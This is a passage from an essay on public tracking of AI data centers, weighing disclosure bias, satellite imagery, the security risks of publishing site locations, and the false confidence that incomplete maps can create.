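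Public tracking can also put more pressure on companies that disclose more. Crusoe and Oracle have published enough about Abilene for outsiders to follow it building by building, while a company that uses shell companies and confidentiality agreements may avoid such attention. If disclosure becomes a disadvantage, other companies will have a reason to disclose less.

Satellite images reduce the bias toward companies that disclose more, because they don't depend on a company's cooperation. They revealed much about Huawei's site at Horinger, where US-style permits weren't available. But images rarely identify who is using a site, so the bias remains when inferring who is training what. Mandatory reporting would work better because it would also apply to companies that disclose little voluntarily.

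Data center locations may be sensitive, because a spy or saboteur could use a public map and some data centers do government work. Baker and colleagues consider the risk that an adversary would use a confidential list of AI data centers to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite this danger, and that governments could reduce the risk through deterrence and physical protection.

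This reply is good for an agreement between governments but less convincing for a public map. A threat of retaliation may deter a state without deterring a terrorist group, and the superpowers exchanged information with each other rather than publishing it. But companies announce many of the largest sites themselves, and a gigawatt campus is obvious to anyone living nearby, so publishing the town and approximate capacity of such a site probably adds little risk. Detailed labels for its power and cooling equipment could add more risk, so a tracker could reasonably withhold some of them and still publish its estimate.

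A map can also make people too confident that they know where the important chips are and how they are being used. Public databases miss many sites, so someone in a country with no large site on the map might still be able to train a frontier model. Ordinary satellite images would almost certainly not have shown OpenAI's training pauses, so officials could also miss a change in how a familiar campus is used.

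Trackers can reply that most people would know even less without them, and that Epoch AI publishes its coverage and uncertainty. But a global coverage figure is of limited use to an official concerned about one country. Trackers could help more by estimating the smallest site they would expect to find in each country, and by distinguishing places they have searched from places where they have received no leads.
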